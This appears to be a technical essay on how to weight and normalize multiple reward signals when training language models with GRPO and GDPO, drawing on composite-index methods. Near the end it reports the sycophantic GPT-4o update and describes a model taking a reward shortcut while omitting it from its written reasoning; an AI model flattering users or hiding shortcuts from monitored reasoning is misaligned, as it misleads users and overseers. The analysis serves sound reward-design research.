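The standard deviations above came from the three responses themselves, so the result depends on which responses are in the group. Suppose the group also included a fourth response, D, a harmless string of gibberish that scores 0 for accuracy, 0 for style and 0.65 for safety. Including D widens the spread of accuracy and style scores and slightly narrows the spread of safety scores. This raises the relative weight of safety from 1.03 to 2.26. The weighted z-scores become 0.55 for C, 0.34 for A and 0.01 for B, which restores the original order of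 these three, even though nobody would consider choosing D.

Ordinary GRPO normalizes only the combined score within each group, which preserves the rollouts' ranking. Normalizing each evaluator's scores separately before combining them can change which of two rollouts ranks higher, as D shows.

Index builders met this problem when they wanted to follow countries over time. If they recompute the mean and standard deviation every year, a country's score can fall even though the country has improved. The handbook's remedy is to use the mean and standard deviation from a reference year for all years. With a min–max scale, new data may also fall outside the old range. If index builders then extend the range, they have to recalculate all the earlier scores to keep them comparable.

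A reward designer can do the same by scoring a large sample of the model's responses before training, then freezing each evaluator's mean and standard deviation. This changes the weights once, in a way anyone can check, and a given response earns the same reward in every batch. But frozen statistics go out of date. If nearly every response passes a format check after 50 steps, the old standard deviation no longer describes the spread of that check's scores. Group statistics adapt automatically, but the normalized scores in each group always average zero, so a plot of that average can't show whether the model is improving. Developers who use group statistics also need to log the raw scores.

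When a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, this can also change what the model learns, beyond adding noise. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) study rewards that depend on the group by design, such as a bonus for differing from the other responses. They prove that GRPO then partly rewards a response for lowering the others' rewards. In one experiment, they trained a model to match the spread of answers in opinion surveys, using two responses per question. Its error rose from 0.20 to 0.49 as it collapsed onto the majority answer. Their experiments don't cover evaluators that score each response on its own and have their scores normalized afterward, so the result suggests a risk in that case but doesn't demonstrate it.

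### How GDPO works

The best-known method of normalizing each evaluator's scores separately is GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which NVIDIA published in January 2026. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a flaw in the usual procedure of adding the scores and then applying GRPO to the total.

The table gives the advantages of two rollouts under three procedures, with two pass/fail checks worth one point each. Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts, so the values are ±0.71 where the earlier formula would give ±1.

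| Points earned | GRPO on the sum | GRPO without the standard deviation | GDPO, before its last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under GRPO, a rollout that passes both checks against a companion that passes neither gets the same push as one that wins by a single check. GDPO gives it twice the push. It works in three steps:

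1. For each evaluator $k$, subtract the group's mean score and divide by the group's standard deviation, which gives $A_k$.
2. Add up the results with the chosen weights, $A = \sum_k w_k A_k$.
3. Subtract the mean of $A$ over the whole training batch and divide by its standard deviation over the batch.

The last step keeps the size of the updates stable when a developer adds evaluators. It rescales the scores for all the prompts in a batch by the same factor, so it preserves the distinctions made by the first two steps. Without it, some of NVIDIA's training runs failed to converge. Ichihara and colleagues had published the first two steps, without weights, four months earlier.

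Liu and colleagues also argue that GDPO can separate rollouts with equal totals, but their example does not show this when the checks have equal weights. In a group of three, the first two rollouts pass only the first check and the third passes only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no training signal. GDPO gives none either, because each rollout's normalized scores on the two checks are equal and opposite, so they sum to zero.

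GDPO does separate equal totals when the checks differ in difficulty. Suppose one of four rollouts passes only the first check, two pass only the second, and the last passes neither. The first gets +0.63, the next two +0.37 each and the last −1.37. GDPO thus pays more for the check that fewer companions passed. For a pass/fail check with a pass rate of $p$ in the group, the gap between passing and failing is

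$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

using the ordinary standard deviation. It is 2 when half the rollouts pass and 4.1 when only one in 16 does. The formula is symmetric, so the gap is also 4.1 when 15 of 16 pass, and the one failure gets a severe penalty.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the designer wants. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that when continuous scores are summed first, combinations with the same total get the same advantage. A designer who trusts the weights wants this, because a weighted sum is meant to treat equal totals as equally good, but both *BalCapRL* and Liu and colleagues treat it as lost information. Liu and colleagues also find that GDPO can produce far more distinct advantage values than the other methods they compare. Random noise would also raise that count, so the case for GDPO has to rest on results from trained models.

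### The tool-calling experiment

In NVIDIA's clearest test, researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using 4,000 examples, 100 training steps and four rollouts per prompt. One evaluator gave 1 point if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The other compared the model's tool calls with the correct ones (tool names, parameter names and parameter values) and gave a score from −3 to 3. The researchers repeated each run five times and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

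| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for both models, though the format gain for the larger one is only 0.6 points.

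The row with 0% is for a common variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 also uses this variant. It fixes the main flaw in the two-rollout example, but here the model never learned the format, falling from 4.74% at the start to 0%. The researchers attribute this to unstable training.

The scales suggest a more specific explanation. Suppose all four rollouts in a group get the tool call completely wrong, but one has the right format. That rollout's raw deviation from the group's mean is +0.75, and the others' are −0.25. If all four instead have the same format score, and one gets the call completely right while the others get it completely wrong, the deviations are +4.5 and −1.5. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the two groups equal influence. Without the division, the training signal for format is one-sixth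 as strong as the signal for correctness. Nobody has tested this explanation, for instance by rescaling the correctness score to the range from 0 to 1 and repeating the run.

The results on NVIDIA's other tasks are more mixed than the paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO suggests. In mathematics, one evaluator rewarded correct answers and another rewarded staying under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% on the AIME competition after training with GDPO, against 23.1% with GRPO. Before training, it scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its responses were too long, compared with 6.5% after GDPO. On some easier benchmarks, larger models did slightly better with GRPO. In programming, with three evaluators, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses. The researchers also varied the weights and made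 one reward conditional on another, which is relevant to how a stated weight actually affects training.

### What separate normalization costs

Dividing scores by a small standard deviation magnifies the differences between them, even when those differences are only noise. If four responses are equally safe and a slightly erratic judge rates them 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, the z-scores are +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others. The z-scores would be the same if one response were perfectly safe and the other three were equally dangerous. If the developer adds the raw scores first, an error of 0.01 is negligible next to the differences in accuracy and style. GDPO normalizes each score before adding, so the error gets full weight on every such prompt.

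*RAGEN-2* (2026) quantifies this for GRPO with a single reward. Its lower bound on the noise in the training signal is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound. GDPO also divides by the standard deviation, separately for each evaluator, so the result is relevant there too. An evaluator's scores become nearly constant when the model has mastered what it measures, so the problem is likely to get worse as training succeeds.

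Most implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) also relies on it to stabilize rewards that hardly vary within a group. But a constant of 0.0001 barely changes the example above, where the standard deviation is 0.004. A designer could get more protection by using a much larger constant, or by skipping an evaluator when the spread of its scores is smaller than its known measurement error.

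The other drawback is a hidden change of weights. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls GDPO's normalization "a form of implicit reward weighting", because the effective weights become $w_k/\sigma_k$, which vary from prompt to prompt. This can break guarantees that a designer built into the coefficients. DeepSeekMath-V2's weights of 0.76 for a proof and 0.24 for the model's self-analysis ensure that a better proof grade always wins. If the standard deviations in a group were 0.4 and 0.1, separate normalization would turn the weights into 1.9 and 2.4. A proof one grade better, a difference of 0.5, would then add 0.95, slightly less than the 0.96 added by a self-analysis that was better by 0.4.

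Weights should be applied after normalization. If a developer multiplies each score by its weight first, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Normalization also removes differences in the size of penalties. If one rollout in 16 incurs a penalty and the others don't, its z-score is −3.9 whether the penalty was 0.1 or 10. This is a problem for vetoes that rely on a large penalty.

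### Later evidence on GDPO

Several groups have since reported gains from normalizing evaluators separately. The earlier translation study by Ichihara and colleagues also found gains, and they were the largest. It had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's Japanese translations with those of the untrained model. Across three base models, the GRPO models won 66.0%, 53.0% and 35.6% of the comparisons, and the separately normalized models won 76.8%, 88.8% and 68.8%. A smaller coefficient on readability might have prevented the same failure, but someone would have had to find it by trial and error.

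In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on a checklist score for following the prompt and a preference score that mostly reflects beauty. Training on both scores with GDPO raised the checklist score by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. Training on the checklist alone raised that score by 6.8% and lowered the preference score by 2.5%. This comparison mainly shows the value of using two evaluators, although the researchers also found GDPO more effective than GRPO when they compared the two directly. Chen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about images and report that GDPO was about 2% more accurate than GRPO on average. Ye and colleagues found GDPO better than GRPO for image captions, but the large gains in their summary are for their whole training method relative to the untrained models.

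Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *CorrGRPO*. They trained four sizes of a coding model with seven evaluators, whose coefficients ranged from 0.05 for formatting to 0.60 for passing every test. The table shows the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Parameters | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
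| 1.5 billion | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO and GRPO are nearly tied for the three smaller models, and GDPO is 1.6 points ahead for the largest. Hu and colleagues are promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to get the best results from GDPO.

CorrGRPO keeps the weighted sum of the scores and changes only the number that GRPO divides by. In ordinary GRPO, the evaluator with the widest scale dominates that number. In one example from the CorrGRPO paper, a single evaluator accounts for 91% of the variance. CorrGRPO divides instead by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between evaluators, which doesn't depend on their scales. All the rollouts in a group share the same divisor, so dividing by it preserves the order of the responses and the relative weights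 the designer set. However, the size of the update still depends on the scale of the scores. If a developer multiplies every score by ten, the advantages also grow tenfold, whereas in GRPO the factor cancels.

The most negative report comes from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from one project's training logs. It lists four attempts at normalizing each reward separately, none of which beat a single reward that gave credit for secondary qualities only when the answer was correct. The plain version, with five separately normalized scores, failed, reportedly because the minor scores diluted the signal for correctness. This is weak evidence against GDPO, since one of the other runs was unstable and another ran out of memory. But the explanation fits the arithmetic. With five equally weighted, uncorrelated evaluators, correctness accounts for only a fifth of the variance in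 the advantage, however wide its original scale.

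## Stated weights and actual influence

In a reward of 0.7 times accuracy plus 0.3 times style, the coefficients set only how much of one score makes up for a loss in the other. Losing 0.1 points of accuracy lowers the reward by 0.07 points, which a gain of about 0.23 points of style would offset. A developer who chooses these weights probably means for accuracy to matter more, but which evaluator determines the best response in a group also depends on how much each one's scores vary and whether they rise and fall together.

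Greco, Ishizaka and colleagues (2018), in *On the Methodological Framework of Composite Indices*, point out that index builders use the word "weight" both for the importance of an indicator and for the trade-off between two indicators. The two are easy to confuse. In budget allocation, a common exercise, experts divide a fixed number of points among the indicators according to importance. The index builders then use those points to set how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another, which they did not ask the experts to judge.

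In the extreme case where every rollout in a group passes the safety check, the check has no effect on their order, whether its coefficient is 0.1 or 100.

### Measuring influence

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, propose measuring an indicator's influence by the share of the index's variance that it explains:

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}(E[y \mid x_i])}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

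$y$ is the index, $x_i$ is one indicator, and $E[y \mid x_i]$ is the average index value among countries with a given value of that indicator. To estimate $S_i$, one plots the index against the indicator, fits a smooth curve through the points, and divides the variance of the fitted values by the variance of the index. If the curve is a straight line, the result is the squared correlation between the two. A value of 0.8 means that holding the indicator fixed would remove 80% of the index's variance on average.

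For a weighted sum of uncorrelated indicators, the measure becomes

$$S_i = \frac{w_i^2 \sigma_i^2}{\sum_h w_h^2 \sigma_h^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation. The weights enter squared, so two indicators with equal spreads and weights of 2 and 1 have shares of 80% and 20%. Doubling an indicator's spread has the same effect as doubling its weight.

Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to the 2009 Human Development Index, using the 142 countries with complete data:

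| Indicator | Stated weight | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 78% |
| School enrolment | 11% | 81% |
| GDP per capita | 33% | 84% |

Enrolment has a third of the weight of life expectancy and about the same influence. The shares add up to far more than 100% because the indicators overlap, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.81. They rank the countries in roughly the same order, so Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". Equal weights can also produce very unequal influence. In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of indicators each have a weight of 2/7, but one explains about two thirds of the variance and the other less than a tenth. This happens because some of the groups are negatively correlated.

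A high share doesn't show that changing an indicator would change the index much. Even if enrolment had no weight in the Human Development Index, it would still predict a country's score, because countries with high enrolment tend to be rich and healthy. Under the actual weights, a country that raised only its enrolment from the bottom of the scale to the top would gain 0.11 points, compared with 0.33 if it did the same with only life expectancy.

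This matters more for rewards than for indexes, because a policy can learn to raise one score without changing the others. Both numbers are therefore useful to a reward designer: the variance share among current rollouts shows which evaluator the next update mostly follows, and the coefficient shows how much reward the policy can gain once it learns to raise one score separately.

With GRPO, a reward component's influence depends on its variance within a group, which can differ greatly from prompt to prompt. For example, suppose the reward is 0.8 for a correct answer plus 0.2 times a style score, and the style scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 in every group and are unrelated to correctness. Correctness explains 99% of the variance in the reward when half the rollouts are correct, but style explains all of it when every rollout is correct. GRPO then divides by the small remaining standard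 deviation, so style differences produce advantages of the same typical size as correctness did on the harder prompt. In a training set with many easy prompts, style could have much more influence than its coefficient of 0.2 suggests.

### Counting one quality twice

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the effect of correlation using the example of a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, each with a weight of one third. If the publication scores have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, publications explain 7/9 of the variance in the ratings and the other two explain 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for these two, but its own formula gives 1/9.) The dean can fix this by standardizing the scores. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with both, then even with standardized scores, teaching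 and administration each explain 66% of the variance and publications only 23%, so a researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as research.

Index builders call it *double counting* when two indicators that measure much the same thing both enter the sum, giving that thing more weight than anyone intended. This mistake is easy to make in a rubric. If a rubric gives one point each for being correct, clear, well organized and easy to follow, a well-written wrong answer gets 3 points and a muddled correct one gets 1. Although the four criteria have equal weight, good writing counts three times as much as correctness because three of them measure it.

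As a partial remedy, Greco and colleagues mention averaging the overlapping indicators before combining them with the rest. In the example, writing and correctness would then be worth one point each. However, choosing the groups also means choosing weights. Italy's wellbeing statistics contain 134 indicators in 12 groups of uneven size, so if every group has the same weight, an indicator in a small group counts for more than one in a large group. Averaging is also wrong if the criteria represent different qualities that the designer wants to reward separately.

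Correlations between criteria may also change during training. Before training, a model's clearer answers may also tend to be better organized. If the model then learns to add headings that raise its score for organization but not clarity, the two scores will become less correlated, and a variance share calculated at the start will be out of date.

### Choosing weights to reach a target

If weights don't produce the intended influence, a designer could calculate new weights from that influence. Paruolo and colleagues derived a formula for this, assuming linear relationships. They tried it on five indexes, and four of them required at least one negative weight.

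In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) extended the method to curved relationships. Their program tries a set of weights, measures each indicator's share of the total influence, and keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the squared differences from the target shares. They also split each indicator's influence into a part that comes from its correlation with the others and a part of its own. To get the second part, they predict the indicator from all the others and measure how much of the index the prediction errors explain. If the errors explain little, changing the indicator's weight will have little effect.

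The method worked well on the Water Retention Index, which rates how well 4,789 European drainage basins hold water. Its five indicators each had a weight of 0.20, but their shares of influence ranged from 0.10 to 0.31. New weights between 0.10 and 0.29 gave all five a share of 0.20. This was possible because the indicators are only weakly correlated.

The Resource Governance Index, which covers oil, gas and mining in 58 countries, has four strongly correlated components. Its developers wanted one of them, reporting practices, to count twice as much as each of the other three.

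| Component | Stated weight and target | Actual share | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and laws | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Reporting practices | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Safeguards and quality controls | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.46 |
| Enabling environment | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The weights in the last column match the targets exactly, but they would make a country lose points for better safeguards. When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, the program put nearly all the weight on reporting practices and still missed the targets. South Africa fell 31 places and Algeria rose 18.

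Becker and colleagues recommend the method for learning about an index and advise against applying its weights blindly. Their warning matters even more for a reward, because a negative weight on a safety score may balance the evaluators' influence across a model's current responses but also rewards the model for becoming less safe. When evaluators overlap heavily, merging or dropping some of them is better than searching for weights that equalize their influence.

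### Equal weights, unequal gains

Rubric criteria can have unequal influence even when a single judge scores them all on the same scale. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study judges that answer "yes" or "no" to each criterion. The score is the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no", so a confident "yes" scores well above zero and a confident "no" well below it.

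They define a criterion's *reward gain* as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't:

$$\Delta_k = E[D_k \mid Y_k = 1] - E[D_k \mid Y_k = 0]$$

where $D_k$ is the judge's score on criterion $k$, and $Y_k$ is 1 if the response truly meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A judge may be sure of itself about whether a response contains a table and hesitant about whether its tone is warm. Meeting the first criterion then adds more to the reward. With a stated weight of $w_k$, the effective weight is $w_k \Delta_k$. On a dataset called PointRubric, the small open model Mistral-7B had an average gain of 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria.

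Suppose response $i$ meets more of the $K$ criteria than response $j$, and so deserves the higher reward. Under equal weights, Fan and colleagues split the difference between their rewards into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta (S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{B} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{G} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{E}$$

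$S_i$ is the number of criteria that response $i$ meets, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. $B$ is what the difference would be if all gains were equal, and it favours the better response. $G$ comes from the unequal gains. $E$ comes from the residuals $\varepsilon$, the amounts by which the judge's scores differ from its usual score for a met or unmet criterion.

For example, suppose three criteria have gains of 30, 12 and 6, which average 16. The better response meets the second and third, and the worse one meets only the first. Then $B$ is 16/3, or about 5.3, and $G$ is about −9.3. Even if the residuals are zero, the worse response scores 4 points higher.

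Unequal gains can also help if the better response meets the high-gain criteria. Mistral-7B's scores put 99.0% of PointRubric pairs in the right order when $G$ was positive and 86.4% when it was negative.

#### Why equalizing the gains backfired

Ranking accuracy fell when Fan and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to rescale each criterion so that its gain is 1. They did this with the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. The table gives the percentage of groups in which the reward ordered every pair correctly, before and after rescaling. The second dataset, RubricHub-6, has six responses per prompt and 16 criteria, and its labels come from a model's review.

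| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Yes/no verdicts | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30 → 70.26 | 31.41 → 30.70 | 74.58 → 71.70 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87 → 12.39 | 2.30 → 3.01 | 13.45 → 12.57 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89 → 79.14 | 62.83 → 62.11 | 85.13 → 82.49 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99 → 21.95 | 17.17 → 17.88 | 36.11 → 30.62 |

Fan and colleagues explain that equalizing removes $G$ but enlarges $E$. It gives each criterion a gain of 1 by dividing the scores by the old gain, which also divides the residuals. A stray difference of 3 points shrinks to 0.1 on a criterion with a gain of 30, but only to 0.5 on one with a gain of 6. The criteria with the smallest gains, where the judge is least decisive, therefore contribute the most noise. GDPO has a similar problem when it divides by a small standard deviation. Dividing by the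 gain would be exactly right if the judge's scores had no residuals.

The rescaling procedure probably exaggerates the fall in accuracy for raw scores. When all the responses in a group met a criterion, or none did, the researchers left its scores unscaled because there was no gain to divide by. The rescaled criteria have a gain of 1, so a stray difference of 3 points on an unscaled criterion can outweigh three real successes. At least one criterion was left unscaled in 114 of the 417 PointRubric groups and 444 of the 565 RubricHub-6 groups. Mixing scaled and unscaled criteria does less damage with probabilities, which already run from 0 to 1, but accuracy still fell by 0.9 to 5.5 points with them. The finding that equalizing doesn't help therefore looks sound, but 15 points is likely too high an estimate of the harm for raw scores.

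Another of their experiments gives a more direct reason to be wary of stated weights. PointRubric gives "hard" criteria a weight of 3 and "soft" ones a weight of 1. Fan and colleagues took the ranking under these official weights as correct and tried to recover it from the judges' scores, using ten combinations of judge and scoring method. Using the official weights instead of equal ones lowered accuracy in four combinations, by less than one percentage point each, and made no difference in two, even though the official weights define the correct ranking. Weights that a small neural network learned from labelled examples beat equal weights in nine of the ten.

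#### Limiting extreme scores

Fan and colleagues recommend a method that leaves the gains unequal and limits how much any one criterion can contribute. It sorts all the scores in a group into a low cluster and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and clips every score to the range between the two medians. With raw scores, clipping raised accuracy from 75.30% to 77.22% for Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 36.99% to 42.12% for Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6. Among the pairs that the researchers analysed by the sign of $G$, clipping corrected 74 but introduced mistakes in 35 that had been correct.

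They then used three of the rewards to train Mistral-7B on writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria each, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. On WritingBench, which scores responses from 10 to 100, the untrained model scored 43.3. Averaged over three training runs, it reached 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipped scores. Every reward used the same judge, criteria and equal weights, so the 6.4-point difference between raw and clipped scores comes from how the reward treats extreme values. Fan and colleagues did not train a model on equalized gains, so there is no evidence of how that would affect a policy.

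### When a smaller weight changes little

A developer who finds that a model prioritizes brevity too highly will probably reduce the weight on brevity. Liu and colleagues tested this adjustment on the mathematics task from their GDPO experiments, using DeepSeek-R1-7B. A correct answer earned one point, and they varied the bonus for staying within 4,000 tokens from 1.0 down to 0.25. In a second series of runs, they gave the bonus only when the answer was also correct.

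The table shows results on AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the share of responses over the limit. Before training, these were 55.4% and 85.6%.

| Length weight | GRPO, plain bonus | GDPO, plain bonus | GRPO, bonus only if correct | GDPO, bonus only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
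| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

With the plain bonus, halving the weight barely changed how often the model went over the length limit. Long answers became noticeably more common only at a weight of 0.25, and they still made up less than 5% of the total.

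Liu and colleagues think this happens because writing less is easier than solving a hard problem, so the model learns it first whatever the weights. In a 500-step run with a smaller model, the length score was almost perfect within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped as the length score rose.

A simple calculation of expected rewards also predicts the pattern. Suppose that on a hard problem the model has a 20% chance of being right if it keeps to the limit and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The expected reward is 0.5 for a long answer. For a short one it is 0.2 plus the bonus, or 1.20, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.45 at the four weights, so the long answer has the higher expected reward only at a weight of 0.25. In general, if $p_s$ and $p_l$ are the chances of success with a short and a long answer, the short answer has the higher expected reward whenever the weight is greater than $p_l - p_s$. At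 a weight of 0.5, exceeding the limit increases the expected reward only on the few problems where it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

If only correct answers can earn the bonus, a short answer's expected reward is $p_s(1+w)$. On the same problem this is at most 0.4, so the long answer earns more at every weight. The short answer can still earn more on problems where extra length adds little accuracy. If it has a 40% chance of being correct and the long answer has a 50% chance, the short answer earns more at any weight above 0.25. The numbers are invented, and GDPO's rescaling would shift the thresholds, but they show why requiring correctness for the bonus could have more effect than cutting the weight fourfold.

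Liu and colleagues say that models trained with the conditional bonus respond more predictably to its weight. This is clearly true of GRPO, where the share of long answers rises steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight falls. With GDPO on AIME, the share jumps from 12.3% to 31.9% when the weight is first reduced and then hardly changes. On MATH, an easier benchmark, it rises more evenly, from 1.4% to 5.1%.

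Averaged over all five benchmarks, at a weight of 1.0, the condition also increased the share of overlong answers, from 0.2% to 4.9% with GDPO and from 0.9% to 10.7% with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4% with GDPO but stayed at 68.3% with GRPO. A developer who mainly wants to save computing time might reasonably prefer the plain bonus.

Once nearly every answer is short, the length score stops varying within groups and has almost no influence on the updates, although its weight has not changed. Some researchers adjust weights during training in response to such changes.

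### Adding a signal without touching the others

Adding an evaluator can weaken the existing ones even if their coefficients stay the same. OpenAI suspects that this helped make an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model, fully rolled out on April 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

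The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses.

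OpenAI gives no weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. With the primary signal alone, the candid response scores higher by 0.2. Adding the ratings with a weight of 0.5 changes the totals to 1.00 and 1.05, so the flattering response now scores higher, even though the primary signal's coefficient is still 1. Any weight above 0.4 on the ratings would reverse the order.

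The primary signal's share of the variance across many responses falls in the same way. If the new signal varies as much as the primary one and is unrelated to it, adding it with a weight of 0.5 reduces the primary signal's share from 100% to 80%. A second such signal would reduce it to 67% and a third to 57%. A developer who tests each addition separately against the original reward will measure a drop to 80% each time and miss the combined drop to 57%.

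OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company has not published an experiment that removes only the new signal. The memory feature may also have contributed. OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The company's pre-release checks missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, a small group of users liked the new model, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users.

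A new term can also change what a reward encourages if it scores the wrong part of a response. Suppose a shortcut always scores 1 point, an honest attempt scores 0.5 on average, and a developer adds a penalty of 0.6 to discourage shortcuts. If the penalty applies to taking the shortcut, the shortcut scores 0.4, less than the honest attempt. If it applies to mentioning the shortcut in the written reasoning, a model can take the shortcut without mentioning it and still get the full point.

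## When a high score can make up for a low one

Under a weighted sum, a response can lose points on safety and earn them back on style. Index builders call such a rule compensatory. The OECD handbook gives an example with two imaginary countries, each scored on four indicators. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on everything. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, which hides the first country's three low scores. The geometric mean is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second.

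A geometric mean also lets a high score offset a low one, but the lower the low score is, the more the high score must rise to offset a further drop of the same size.

### Exchange rates between evaluators

The *exchange rate* between evaluators $i$ and $j$ is the number of points on $j$ that make up for losing one point on $i$. Under a weighted sum it is

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j}$$

for every response, good or bad. Under a weighted geometric mean, $\prod_k x_k^{w_k}$, it is

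$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} \cdot \frac{x_j}{x_i}$$

for small changes, so it depends on the scores that the response already has. Take response B from the running example, which scores 0.95 for accuracy, 0.95 for style and 0.30 for safety. With equal weights, losing 0.01 of safety takes 0.032 of accuracy to offset. For response C, which has 0.95 for safety and only 0.50 for accuracy, 0.005 is enough. Under the plain mean the answer is 0.01 for both.

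Neither formula includes a third evaluator's score. The handbook calls this property preference independence and describes it as a very strong condition. In its counterexample, several acidifying pollutants together do much more harm to plants than the sum of their separate effects. Rubrics often violate the condition too. For example, how much clarity a precise dose is worth depends on whether the response names the right drug. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that many rubric rewards add up criteria as if they were independent. Switching to a geometric mean doesn't solve this problem, because its exchange rate between dose and clarity doesn't depend on the choice of drug either.

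### From the average to the minimum

The arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family, the *power means*:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. With equal weights, the exchange rate is $(x_j/x_i)^{1-p}$, so a lower $p$ makes a low score harder to offset. The table applies the formula to the three responses.

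| Rule | $p$ | A | B | C | Order | Accuracy needed to offset 0.01 of safety in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic mean | 2 | 0.700 | 0.795 | 0.710 | B, C, A | 0.003 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.683 | B, A, C | 0.010 |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.670 | A, B, C | 0.018 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.700 | 0.647 | 0.658 | A, C, B | 0.032 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.700 | 0.552 | 0.636 | A, C, B | 0.100 |
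| Minimum | −∞ | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.500 | A, C, B | No amount |

A overtakes B when $p$ falls below about 0.58. Values above 1 favour uneven responses, which is rarely what a designer wants.

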